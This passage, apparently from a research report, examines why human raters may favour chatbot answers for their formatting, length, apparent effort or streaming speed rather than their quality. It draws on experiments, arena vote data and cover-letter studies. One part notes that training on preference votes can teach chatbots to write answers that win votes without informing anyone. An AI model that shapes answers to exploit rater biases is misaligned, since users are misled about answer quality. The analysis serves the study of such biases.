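Formatting can also affect how well an argument seems to hold together. Here is a weak argument that a chatbot might give the annotator, written as a paragraph:

> You should owe no tax in the country that pays your pension, because it mainly taxes residents and you will no longer live there. It does tax some payments to people abroad, but mostly rents and wages, so your pension should be exempt.

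The weak point is in the second sentence. If the taxable payments are *mostly* rents and wages, some are something else, and pensions may be among them. A reader can notice this without knowing any tax law. Here is the same argument as a list:

- **Residence:** You will no longer live in the country that pays your pension.
- **General rule:** That country mainly taxes people who live there.
- **Payments abroad:** It taxes some payments to people abroad, mostly rents and wages.
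- **Your pension:** It should be exempt.

The list makes almost the same claims, but it leaves out the words that connected them.

| Word in the paragraph | What it tells the reader | What happens in the list |
|---|---|---|
| "because" | Moving away is the reason for owing no tax | The reader has to guess which points support the last one |
| "and" | The first reason works only together with the second | They look like two separate reasons |
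| "but" | The taxes on payments abroad are an objection, and a reply follows | The objection looks like one more supporting point |
| "so" | The exemption is supposed to follow from "mostly rents and wages" | The exemption looks like a fact in its own right |

The last row matters most. The word "so" in the paragraph prompts readers to check whether the conclusion follows, while in the list the conclusion gets its own bold heading, just like the points that are supposed to support it.

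The list also presents one argument as four points, which makes it more persuasive to readers who count points. Suppose again that the annotator starts with even odds and that each independent argument multiplies them by 1.5. The paragraph makes one argument, so it should leave her 60% confident. If she mistakes the four bullets for four independent arguments, she will be 84% confident.

A list can still show how its points connect. A writer can begin a bullet with "because", and numbered steps can make a calculation easier to check. A list of documents to send to the tax office loses nothing by being a list, because the items have no logical order. An attentive reader might even find the flaw more easily in the list, since the last bullet plainly has no support. The risk is greatest when the points depend on one another and the reader doesn't stop to ask how.

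### Experiments that change only the formatting

In large collections of votes on AI answers, those with bold type, headings and lists tend to win. But these features also tend to appear together and in longer answers, as Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) point out for French votes in *What Wins a Vote?*, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Showing people the same answer with and without formatting avoids this problem, but researchers seem to have run few such experiments on AI answers, and the two described here are small.

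The larger one is by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had the language model GPT-4o answer 100 short questions that people had put to chatbots, then rewrite each answer to be "more structured" without changing anything else. Because rewriting can alter a text in other ways, they also had the model rewrite the structured version to remove the structure, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

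Reward models, which predict what people will prefer, scored the structured answer higher 89.5% of the time, and Bharadwaj and colleagues say that people preferred it equally often. When the researchers added jargon instead of structure, most raters preferred the result in only 20.9% of comparisons, so they were not simply favouring the more heavily altered version.

Counting only the majority vote of three raters makes the preference look stronger than it was in the individual votes. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three raters agreed on only about 42% of the pairs with a clear winner. If they were about as likely to be unanimous when the structured answer won as when it lost, roughly three in four individual votes went to the structured answer. That is still a strong preference, but there are reasons to doubt how far it carries over to ordinary voting.

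The instructions told raters to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers, which may have made formatting seem more important. The two answers also said the same thing, so raters had little else to go on. In ordinary comparisons the content differs too. In a sample of 2,500 such pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

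The prompt printed in the paper's appendix for removing structure is an instruction to remove language that agrees with the user, and it does not mention structure. The same wording appears in the paper's test of flattery, where it makes sense. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers used that prompt, the "plain" answers may have kept much of their structure and lost some friendliness instead.

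Bharadwaj and colleagues asked which answer people preferred, not which was more accurate or better argued. Their raters may have found the structured answers easier to use, which would be a good reason to choose them. The paper's example of the two styles is a sentence naming three benefits of exercise and a numbered list of the same three. Turning that sentence into a list loses no logical links, because the sentence only names the benefits and doesn't connect them.

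This uncertainty affects what developers should do. After Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to favour structured answers less, the models disagreed with people on 17.3% of pairs, up from 12.6%, though the increase could easily be due to chance. More disagreement is a loss if people's preference for structure is warranted, but if that preference is partly a bias, the retraining should produce some disagreement.

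The smaller experiment, in *Judging the Judges* (2026), compared 30 answers in prose with versions in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. Two people chose the version they would prefer to read and use, and four of five language models chose markdown more often than they did. The paper counts this as bias because human readers did not share the models' preference. But one of the two people was the paper's first author. A preference that people share can also be a bias if it is stronger than the formatting justifies. The paper calls for a larger study with more annotators.

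Results also depend on what researchers measure. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) randomly varied how an AI search tool displayed its sources, a feature of page design rather than markdown. The display had little effect on how credible people found the tool, but a permanent sidebar of sources made people agree more with claims about the topic. Wood and colleagues similarly found that longer arguments changed some students' opinions but not their ratings of the arguments. A study that only asks people how credible a formatted answer seems could therefore miss an effect on what they believe.

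Researchers could separate the effects of formatting by also varying the soundness of the argument. Neither of the two experiments on AI answers did this. Researchers would write a sound and a weak argument for the same conclusion, present each as prose and as bullets, and ask people how convincing each version is. The table uses invented ratings out of 100 to show what each effect would look like on its own.

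| Version | Sound argument | Weak argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Bullets, if they help people follow the argument | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Bullets, if they only look professional | 78 | 58 | 20 |
| Bullets, if they hide missing links | 70 | 60 | 10 |

If bullet points only make an answer look professional, they give neither of two identically formatted answers an advantage. But if they hide missing connections between ideas, they help the weaker answer more, and annotators would choose it more often than they would without bullets.

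## Perceived effort as a sign of quality

The longer pension answer, with its headings and eight numbered points, also looks as if it took more work. An annotator who rates it higher for that reason is using the effort heuristic. This is often reasonable. For example, an accountant who spends three hours on a tax return will usually make fewer mistakes than one who spends ten minutes.

People also overvalue things they have worked on themselves, but that is a separate effect. In *The 'IKEA Effect'*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) had people assemble IKEA boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets, and found that participants valued their own amateurish creations about as highly as the work of experts. A visitor to a ranking site who spends ten minutes on her prompt may like the replies more for the same reason, but this gives neither reply an advantage because both answer the same prompt.

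The effort heuristic, which concerns the quality of the work, also differs from the effort moralization effect, in which people admire effort morally. A teacher may think a diligent student a better person than a lazy one without thinking her essay any better. In *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, Tissot and Roth set out to replicate the moralization effect in several countries.

### A poem, two paintings and a piece of armour

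Kruger and colleagues (2004), in *The Effort Heuristic*, tested whether people infer quality from effort by changing how long people believed a work had taken. In the first experiment, participants rated how much they liked a poem and how good it was, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Those who thought the poet had spent 18 hours on it gave higher ratings and a higher price than those who thought the poet had spent 4 hours.

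In another experiment, participants rated two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*, and then compared them directly. The experimenters told half of them that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and told the other half the reverse. Participants who thought *12 Lines* had taken longer preferred it, and those who thought *Big Abstract* had taken longer tended to prefer that one. Self-described art experts seemed to rely on the stated hours as much as everyone else did.

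The last experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour. Participants learned that a blacksmith had spent either 110 or 15 hours on the final piece, and saw it in either high or low resolution. The hours affected ratings more when low resolution made the quality of the piece harder to see. The annotator is in a similar position with the pension answer, since she can read every word but cannot tell whether the claims are right.

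The armour result doesn't establish a bias, because a sensible judge should also rely more on the hours when the picture is poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hours alone predict a quality of 70 out of 100 for the 110-hour piece and 50 for the 15-hour piece, with a typical error of 10 points. If looking at the picture gives an estimate with a typical error of $\sigma$ points, and the two errors are unrelated, the best weight to put on the hours is

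$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 10^2}$$

With a sharp picture and $\sigma = 5$, the weight is 0.2, so the difference in hours should change the rating by 4 points. With a blurred picture and $\sigma = 20$, the weight is 0.8, so the change should be 16 points. We can't tell whether participants gave the hours too much weight without knowing how well hours predict the quality of real armour.

In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (2023), Ziano, Yeung and colleagues tried to replicate the poem and painting experiments. With participants from the crowdwork site MTurk, they found support for the painting result but not for the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it again on another site, Prolific, with mixed results. They did not repeat the armour experiment.

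This record makes it harder to apply the finding to AI answers, because the poem was the only piece of writing in the original study. However, a preference vote resembles the painting experiment in format, because the rater compares two works. Participants who saw both paintings also learned both times, and 4 hours sounds short next to 26. Someone who learns only that a poem took 4 hours may not know whether that is a lot. Seeing two different times may also have helped participants guess what the researchers expected, which would be a less interesting reason for the painting result to replicate.

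### Effort or talent

People infer quality from effort only if they believe that good work takes effort. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, brought to mind either this belief or the belief that good art takes talent. They presented the belief openly in one experiment, and in the other they changed only whether participants first judged the quality of the work or the talent of the artist. In both experiments, participants inferred high quality from high effort only when they had the belief about effort in mind.

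If the order of two questions can have this effect, the order of questions on a rating form might matter too. Annotators who are first asked how expert an answer sounds could start thinking about ability, and so give less credit for apparent work than annotators who are first asked about overall quality. Effort does not always impress people, however. In *Naturals and strivers*, Tsay and Banaji (2011) found that people favoured talented "naturals" over hard-working "strivers" even when the two had achieved the same. Expert judges' choices also did not match their stated beliefs about achievement, so asking raters whether they value hard work may reveal little about how they vote.

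Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, describe a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged an algorithm's predictions as less accurate when it produced them slowly. People took the slowness as a sign of effort, but gave no credit for it because they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that takes a minute to name the capital of France should look worse than one that answers at once.

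### The labor illusion

The labor illusion is people's tendency to value a service more when they see work being done for them. Buell and Norton (2011) studied it in *The Labor Illusion* using a fake travel website. In their first experiment, 266 people searched for the same flight and got identical results, either immediately or after a wait of 10 to 60 seconds. During the wait, some people saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites the service was searching and an animation of the fares it was finding.

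Afterwards, people rated the service on questions such as whether it was high quality and what they would pay for it. The average rating was 5.36 out of 7 with the display of work and 4.96 with only the bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, but the display raised them by about the same amount however long the wait was.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried two rival sites, one instant and one that made them wait, and chose between them. When the slower site displayed its work, 62% chose it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% chose it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60. For such small groups, 62% and 63% are not far above half, so the experiment is better evidence that showing the work makes waiting tolerable than that people prefer to wait.

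A third experiment, with 143 people, separated the display from the wait and from information about how much work the site did. Some participants saw a list of about 100 sites that the service was "preparing to search", but no display of the search itself.

| What people saw | Perceived effort (1 to 7) | Perceived value (1 to 7) | Sites they thought it had searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant results | 5.07 | 4.76 | 19 |
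| List of sites, then instant results | 5.13 | 4.97 | 25 |
| 30 seconds with a progress bar | 4.59 | 3.82 | 21 |
| List of sites, then 30 seconds with a progress bar | 4.75 | 4.49 | 53 |
| 30 seconds with the display of work | 5.50 | 5.13 | 28 |

Waiting with only a progress bar did not make people think the site had worked harder than one with instant results. If anything, they thought it had done less. People who saw the list and then waited believed the site had searched the most places, yet they valued it less than people who watched it work. Apparently, believing that a machine has done a lot is not enough to make people value the result.

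Buell and Norton argue that when a site displays its work, people feel it has put in effort for them, which makes them grateful, and that this gratitude makes them value the service more. The ratings statistically fit this sequence. But they all came from the same questionnaire, and the questions about "effort" included ones about the site's expertise and thoroughness. Someone who simply liked the site would probably have rated it highly on every question.

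Displays of work can also accompany real improvements. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay found that letting food service customers and staff see each other raised customer-reported quality by 17.3% and made service 13.2% faster. The staff may have worked better when they could see whom they were serving, so the higher ratings could reflect a real improvement in quality.

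### Waiting for the first word

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a pause makes a chatbot's answers seem better. In the study, 240 people in the United States did three tasks with a chatbot's help, such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. Depending on the group, the chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing the first word of each answer, then showed the rest at the same pace for everyone.

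People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The difference between 2 and 9 seconds has an effect size of about 0.3. People also rated the answers more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19), but usefulness after 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The wait had no detectable effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust. After a correction for testing seven ratings, the result for thoughtfulness is borderline and the result for usefulness is no longer significant.

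Thoughtfulness is also very close to effort, so a person who says that an answer seems more thoughtful after a pause may mean little more than that the chatbot seemed to be thinking. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people take a pause as a sign of effort than that they think the answer is more likely to be right, especially since trust did not change.

Many people did not even take the delay as a sign of effort. Of the 140 who noticed it, 43 described it as the chatbot thinking or processing, while 63 said that it had made little or no difference to them. Some worried instead that their connection had failed. Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. A slow connection would exceed that limit if it added more than 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, but it would have to add more than 4 seconds in the 20-second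 group. The exclusions may therefore have left groups that differed in more than the wait.

### The same answer, streamed or replayed

Chatbots normally "stream" their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. In March 2026, compar:IA, a public chatbot arena run by the French Ministry of Culture, started storing answers to save money. When a visitor typed a question that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly either replayed a stored answer or had the model write a fresh one. The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming, but the code cut the pauses short. Half of the replays took 0.3 seconds or less, while the median fresh answer took 4.3 seconds.

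Chen and colleagues used this lottery to measure how instant delivery affects an answer's chance of winning. They analysed 1,005 decisive votes, excluding ties. Among answers to the same prompt, a replay lowered the chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 34).

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so replayed and fresh answers might have differed in content. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed fresh and when replayed. The texts won 57% of these votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. This comparison was not random, because every text had to appear fresh before the site could replay it, but its result agrees closely with the lottery's. The speed at which a text appears is no evidence of its quality, so for anyone judging the text itself, the whole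 difference is bias.

Visitors could attach reasons to their votes, and none of the available reasons mentioned speed. When a text was a replay, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. A developer who read only these reasons would conclude that the replayed text needed more content or better facts.

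In the lottery, only prompts that several people had typed in the same words could trigger a replay, and answers to the ten most common prompts made up 62% of the eligible answers. Many of the prompts were short, such as a request for the capital of France. The penalty looked larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19), but the test of whether it grew with length was not significant. The size of the penalty for an unusual question about pension tax is uncertain.

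If people give credit for time as such, answers that take longer to stream should win more often. Chen and colleagues tested this with fresh answers, using slowdowns that heavy demand caused in some models on some days, regardless of what the visitor asked. Across 80,205 votes, they estimated that doubling the streaming time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points, so slower streaming had no detectable benefit. Visitors were also about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question each time the wait doubled.

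This result is compatible with the higher thoughtfulness ratings that Tan and colleagues found when they delayed the first word, because compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have begun. A slow start by one model therefore delays both answers equally, and a visitor would have trouble knowing which model to credit with more thought.

### Effort or easier reading

The penalty for replays looks like the labor illusion, because readers could see work going into the streamed answer but not the replayed one. Chen and colleagues note that streaming may also make an answer easier to read, since people tend to follow words that appear at a comfortable pace and skim a full block of text. They cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2025) in which people rated the quality of AI-written text highest when it appeared slightly faster than average reading speed, which was also the pace they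 found most comfortable. The effect on quality ratings was small.

Both explanations also predict that slower streaming adds nothing. A visitor who watches a chatbot write 300 words has seen the same work whether it took 10 seconds or 20. If the words already appear more slowly than she reads, slowing them further doesn't make them easier to follow.

The reasons voters gave don't show which explanation is right. A voter might call a replayed answer incomplete because she assumes an instant answer must have left something out, or because she skimmed it and missed much of its content.

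Part of the penalty may come from seeing a finished answer beside one that is still growing. When both answers were fresh, visitors gave an individual answer a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate for a replay was 3.0 percentage points lower when the other answer was fresh, and 1.4 points lower when the other was also a replay. About half of the penalty on this measure therefore remained when neither answer was visibly growing.

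Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate perceived effort from ease of reading. All readers would see the same answer, either streamed at a readable pace or shown mostly in a final burst. Half of them would also be told that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. This information should reduce the advantage of streaming if streaming helps because it looks like effort, but should make no difference if it helps because the answer is easier to read. A quiz on the content would also be useful, because readers who skimmed the burst should remember less of it, whereas readers who merely assumed that it took no work should remember as much as anyone else.

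### From more words to more effort

These experiments give some support to the idea that people judge work to be better when they think it took more effort, but none tested whether a longer text seems to have taken more effort. Kruger and colleagues told people how many hours a work had taken, Buell and Norton displayed a search, Tan and colleagues delayed the first word, and compar:IA changed how quickly the words appeared. The effort explanation assumes that the annotator with the pension question makes both inferences, from length to effort and from effort to quality.

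Readers infer effort from the text itself in at least one case. Lim and Maslowska found that typos in a restaurant review made the writer seem to have tried less. Length could plausibly work in a similar way for human writers, though not always. In 1656 Blaise Pascal apologised for a long letter because he hadn't had time to make it shorter. Length is a less plausible sign of effort for a chatbot, which can write eight points almost as easily as three. Signalling theory also raises the question of whether length can reveal quality at all when it takes the writer so little effort.

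Showing more work does not reliably bring more credit. In another experiment, Buell and Norton had their travel site search either 3 or 36 sites in the same 30 seconds. Among people who watched the search, the average value rating was 4.65 for 3 sites and 5.16 for 36. However, in this sample of 116, the number of sites had no significant effect overall, and its effect did not differ significantly between people who watched the search and those who didn't, so the extra work may have helped a little or not at all.

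In the compar:IA votes, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 points more often. Most of this advantage can't have come from visitors watching the model work for longer, because the estimates for slower streaming allow a gain of at most about 2 points when an answer of the same length takes 2.7 times as long. The longer answers may have contained more useful information, or they may have looked like more work on the page.

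To find out how much of the effect of length depends on perceived effort, researchers could estimate both steps:

$$\text{effect through effort} = a \times b$$

Here $a$ is how much 100 extra words raise perceived effort, and $b$ is how much each point of perceived effort raises the rating. For example, if 100 extra words raise perceived effort by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and each of those points raises a rating out of 100 by 2 points, perceived effort adds 0.6 points to the rating per 100 words. If ratings rise by 3 points per 100 words in total, perceived effort accounts for a fifth of the increase.

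Estimating $a$ is fairly easy, because researchers can vary the length and ask how much work each version seems to have taken. Experiments that add padding to answers could easily include that question. Estimating $b$ from the same questionnaire would repeat the problem with the travel site, because people who like an answer for any reason may also say it took more work. Researchers would have to vary the apparent effort separately, for instance by telling half the annotators that the model spent equally long on both pension answers. If those annotators believed it and still favoured the longer answer as much as the other half did, perceived effort would not explain their preference.

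## Length as a costly signal, and what happens when text is cheap to produce

Economists' theory of when effort reveals quality began with job applicants. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but can see how much schooling she has. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that employers can learn something from schooling even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that it is harder for less productive people. Anyone could stay in school longer, but only the productive find it worth the effort. Schooling is then a costly signal, an act that reveals quality because it is harder for a low-quality sender than for a high-quality one. If it were equally hard for everyone, it would be worthwhile for everyone or for no one, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

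### When a long text pays only for careful writers

Suppose readers believe that careful writers write at least 400 words, and that being thought careful is worth 10 units of effort to any writer. Writing 100 words takes a careful writer 1 unit, because she knows the subject and can add an exception from memory, but it takes a careless writer 3, because he has to look everything up. A 400-word text therefore takes the careful writer 4 units and leaves her 6 better off. The careless writer would need 12 units and end up 2 worse off, so he writes something shorter, and the readers' belief is correct.

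More generally, a length of $L$ hundred words separates the two writers if

$$c_{\text{careful}}\,L < B < c_{\text{careless}}\,L$$

where $B$ is the value of being thought careful and each $c$ is a cost per 100 words. With these numbers, any length between about 333 and 1,000 words will do. A shorter text pays for both writers, and a longer one pays for neither.

If a machine writes the text, at a cost of 0.1 per 100 words for both writers, any text under 10,000 words is worthwhile for both and any longer text is worthwhile for neither, so no length distinguishes them. The signal fails more because the costs are equal than because they are low. If the machine instead cut each writer's cost to a tenth, to 0.1 and 0.3, lengths between about 3,300 and 10,000 words would still distinguish them. But a pension adviser would then have to send her client more than about 3,300 words, something like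 a book chapter, to prove that she had been careful.

A careless writer could fill 400 words by padding, rather than by looking things up as the example assumes, and padding takes him no more effort than it takes her. Length was therefore a doubtful signal even when people typed every word, unless readers noticed padding and marked it down. Relevant detail is a better candidate, because a writer can't produce it without reading or knowing something.

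### What a reader should conclude from length

A reader doesn't need to know anyone's costs, only how many good and poor texts are long. Suppose that half of all texts are good, and that 70% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones are long. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a long text is good:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{long}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.70$$

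If easier text production raises the share of poor texts that are long to 65% and changes nothing else, the probability that a long text is good falls to 0.35/0.675, or about 0.52. The probability that a short text is good rises from 0.30 to 0.46.

The change is larger for someone choosing between two texts. Suppose she compares a good answer with a poor one, drawn separately, and only one of them is long. The long answer is the good one 84% of the time before the change and 56% of the time afterwards. If she keeps trusting length as much as she did before, she becomes biased toward long answers.

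### Cover letters on a freelancing site

The most detailed evidence that cheap text weakens a signal comes from cover letters. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Employers there badly need a shortcut. Around 60 applications can arrive within a few minutes, as Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

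Galdin and Silbert treated tailoring, not length, as the signal. A language model scored each letter from 0 to 18, mostly on how well it responded to the particular job, and near-copies of the applicant's other letters got no credit for tailoring. The researchers measured effort by how long the applicant took to apply after opening the job post.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the data largely fit Spence's model. An applicant's letters were better tailored when she spent longer on them. Employers favoured tailored letters, and applicants who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Even then the signal took little time, about a minute and a half for the average application. General qualities such as clear English and a professional tone also improved with time spent, but they had no detectable effect on hiring.

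| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a letter | 79 words | 104 words |
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Cut in price that would help an applicant as much as a typical step up in tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star finish per point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | None |

The last two rows compare the period before ChatGPT with applications from late March 2024 onwards, and a "typical step" is one standard deviation. Scores varied more in the later period, so the value of a single point fell more sharply than the value of a typical step, from about $9 to about $3. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took more time tended to be less tailored.

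These are comparisons over time, and other things changed too. Applications per job more than doubled, and an employer with 63 letters to read may skim them regardless of who wrote them. Galdin and Silbert based the price figures on applications that employers probably looked at, judging by their clicks, but clicks don't show how closely employers read them.

Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated hiring with letters removed as a source of information and everything else kept the same. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge more, so they were hired less often when employers had little information besides price. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what happened, because the simulation makes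 letters worthless, whereas the measured value of tailoring fell by about two-fifths.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site with a design closer to an experiment. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter from the job description. Cui and colleagues compared how letters changed over the following months for workers with and without access. Their measure of tailoring, based on how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, hardly depends on the letter's length.

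Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the button raised it by 1.31. Workers who had written generic letters gained the most, as one would expect if the tool evens out the effort workers need to tailor a letter. Access also seemed to raise the chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, but that result failed checks on whether the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

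Across 5.8 million applications, the link between tailoring and hearing from the employer weakened by 51.8% after the launch, and the link with getting an offer disappeared. This part of the study has no control group, because employers received letters from both kinds of worker. The release of GPT-4 a month earlier may also have contributed. Meanwhile, the link between a worker's reputation score and hearing from the employer strengthened by 22%.

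The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project stayed about the same. The simulation also predicts very little change in how many jobs get filled, so steady hiring is consistent with the simulation. The steady completion rate fits less well with a marked fall in the ability of the people hired. Reputation may have replaced the letters, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics they observed explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Five months may also be too short to tell, and whether a job was completed is a coarse measure of how well someone did it.

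The two papers describe the same site and AI tool, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. *Labor market signals* (2026) provides a more independent check, with two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but interview invitations did not increase. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters.

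In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about a paper with that title, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can either blur or sharpen the difference between good and poor senders, depending on a "covariance term". This presumably means whether skilled people gain more from the tool than unskilled people do. On Freelancer.com, skilled people gained less than unskilled people from using AI to tailor their applications.

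But the more skilled writers also spent longer editing what the button produced. Among letters by the same worker, an extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the chance of an offer, which is large compared with the average of 0.44%. Workers may have edited more when a job suited them. But if the editing helped, careful applicants could still stand out by spending time on it.

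### Complex prose in scientific papers

In science, the link between complex writing and quality seems to have reversed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from three archives for *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They used a statistical detector to find abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and quality by whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

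Among papers without detected AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, which fits the earlier finding that students who use more long words get better grades. AI-assisted papers had more complex writing on average, but the more complex ones were less likely to be published. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

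Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research, but they don't claim to have identified a cause. The detector uses only abstracts and probably misses authors who edit heavily, so the "AI-assisted" group may over-represent people who pasted in the model's output. Within that group, the papers with the most complex language may be those whose authors edited least and perhaps also took the least care over the research.

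Reviewers' scores are also a flawed measure of quality, because reviewers read the prose before they decide, and some may dislike writing that sounds like a chatbot's. Their scores would then fall as the writing sounded more like a chatbot's, even if the research were just as good. Unlike the IQ test in Hammond's study, this measure comes from people who have seen the cue.

A reader who can't tell which papers had AI help has to judge the mixture. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that, by September 2024, language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers, and up to 9% of papers in mathematics and in the *Nature* journals. Suppose complex writing predicted high quality in papers without AI help exactly as strongly as it predicted low quality in papers with it, and the two groups were otherwise alike. Complexity would then remain a positive, though weaker, sign of quality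 in the mixture until half of the papers had AI help. The share has probably grown since 2024 and the models have improved, so the relationships found then may no longer hold.

### Whether readers relearn what a cue is worth

If readers soon noticed that a cue had become less informative, their bias toward it would be temporary. Some employers seem to have noticed. Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and hearing from the employer weakened by 51.0% among employers who had hired on the site before the button arrived, and by 28.5% among those who had not. Much of the drop came within the first month.

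That is too quick for most employers to have learned from disappointing hires, and few hire often enough to learn that way. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may have drawn conclusions from news about AI or from the sudden increase in polished letters. Experienced employers knew what the letters used to look like, so the change would have been more obvious to them.

Many employers may also not have changed how they judged letters. Before the button, a letter that shared many words with the job post usually came from someone who had thought about the job, and employers may have been responding to signs of that thought. Because the button lets applicants match the post's wording without thinking about the job, the decisions of an employer who had always looked for those signs would now be less closely linked to the shared words.

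One finding counts against this explanation. The link fell by 69.8% for letters written with the button, but it also fell by 35.8% for letters written without it. Employers whose standards hadn't changed should have kept rewarding letters written without the button. However, workers may have written some of those with ChatGPT, which Freelancer.com couldn't observe.

If employers did discount tailoring in every letter, they also hurt applicants who still wrote their own. The recruiters in *Labor market signals*, however, valued good letters written by people more highly once they learned that applicants were using language models. To do that, a reader needs some way to tell those letters from ones written by a model.

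Even on Freelancer.com, employers seem not to have adjusted fully. By 2024, tailoring no longer predicted that a job would end with a five-star rating, yet employers still valued a typical increase in tailoring at $14.85. They may be biased towards tailored letters, but the evidence is only suggestive because only people who got the job are rated. An employer who hires someone despite a generic letter has probably seen other merits in her, which would hide part of any real link between tailoring and ratings.

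Annotators have a harder time relearning because they seldom get the feedback that an employer gets from the finished work. The annotator with the pension question could notice, as the employers may have, that nearly every answer is now long. She could then infer that length no longer sets an answer apart, but she still wouldn't know how much credit to give for length.

### Length as a sign of completeness

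The annotator shouldn't necessarily ignore length. An employer reads a cover letter to learn about the applicant, but she is judging the answer itself. A long answer may be better because it covers more, however little effort it took to write. A four-sentence answer can't say much about tax treaties, lump sums and the special rules for government pensions, and if her question depends on one of these, it may have left that out.

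Shortness is better evidence that an answer is incomplete than length is that it is complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all answers are complete, and that 95% of the complete ones and 65% of the incomplete ones are long. Learning that an answer is long raises the probability that it is complete only from 0.5 to 0.59, because padding is common. Learning that it is short lowers the probability to 0.125, because a short answer seldom has room for everything. An annotator therefore has good reason to doubt a four-sentence answer, but little reason to be impressed by one that fills a screen and a half. Neither inference would hold for a question that one sentence can settle.

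Galdin and Silbert also distinguish writing to persuade from writing to inform. When text is easy to produce, persuasive writing can become useless as evidence, because everyone sends the most persuasive version. Informative writing can improve, for example when employers get help writing fuller job descriptions, which they want applicants to understand. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, similarly noted that signals are fairly simple when both sides want accurate information to be conveyed.

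A person who asks a chatbot a question wants to be informed, and the developer has good reason to want that too. But a developer who trains on preference votes is also training the chatbot to write answers that win votes, which they can do without informing anyone.

### Length that nobody chose

Spence's model assumes that the sender weighs the cost of a signal against its reward. Nobody does this for each chatbot answer. An answer's length depends on the question, any instructions and the model's training. If raters have favoured long answers, training on their votes can make both correct and incorrect answers longer.

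The letters on Freelancer.com show how a tool can set the length. Letters written with the site's button averaged 155 words, with a standard deviation of 43. Before ChatGPT, letters averaged 89 words with a standard deviation of 50, so their lengths varied about twice as much relative to the average. Workers could edit the generated text, but they submitted over three-quarters of these letters within a minute of pressing the button. A careful applicant and a careless one would often have sent letters of similar length.

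The developer, who pays for the computing, is the closest equivalent to Spence's sender. A hundred words of false tax advice cost about as much to generate as a hundred words of correct advice. This is the equal-cost case, in which no length separates good answers from poor ones. A developer could pay for more computing to check an answer before showing it, but the checking might just as easily shorten the answer as lengthen it.

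An answer's length can still indicate which chatbot wrote it. If one chatbot usually writes 400 words and another 150, the longer pension answer probably came from the first. That helps the annotator only if the wordier chatbot is also more accurate on questions like hers.

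## When added material lowers the judgment

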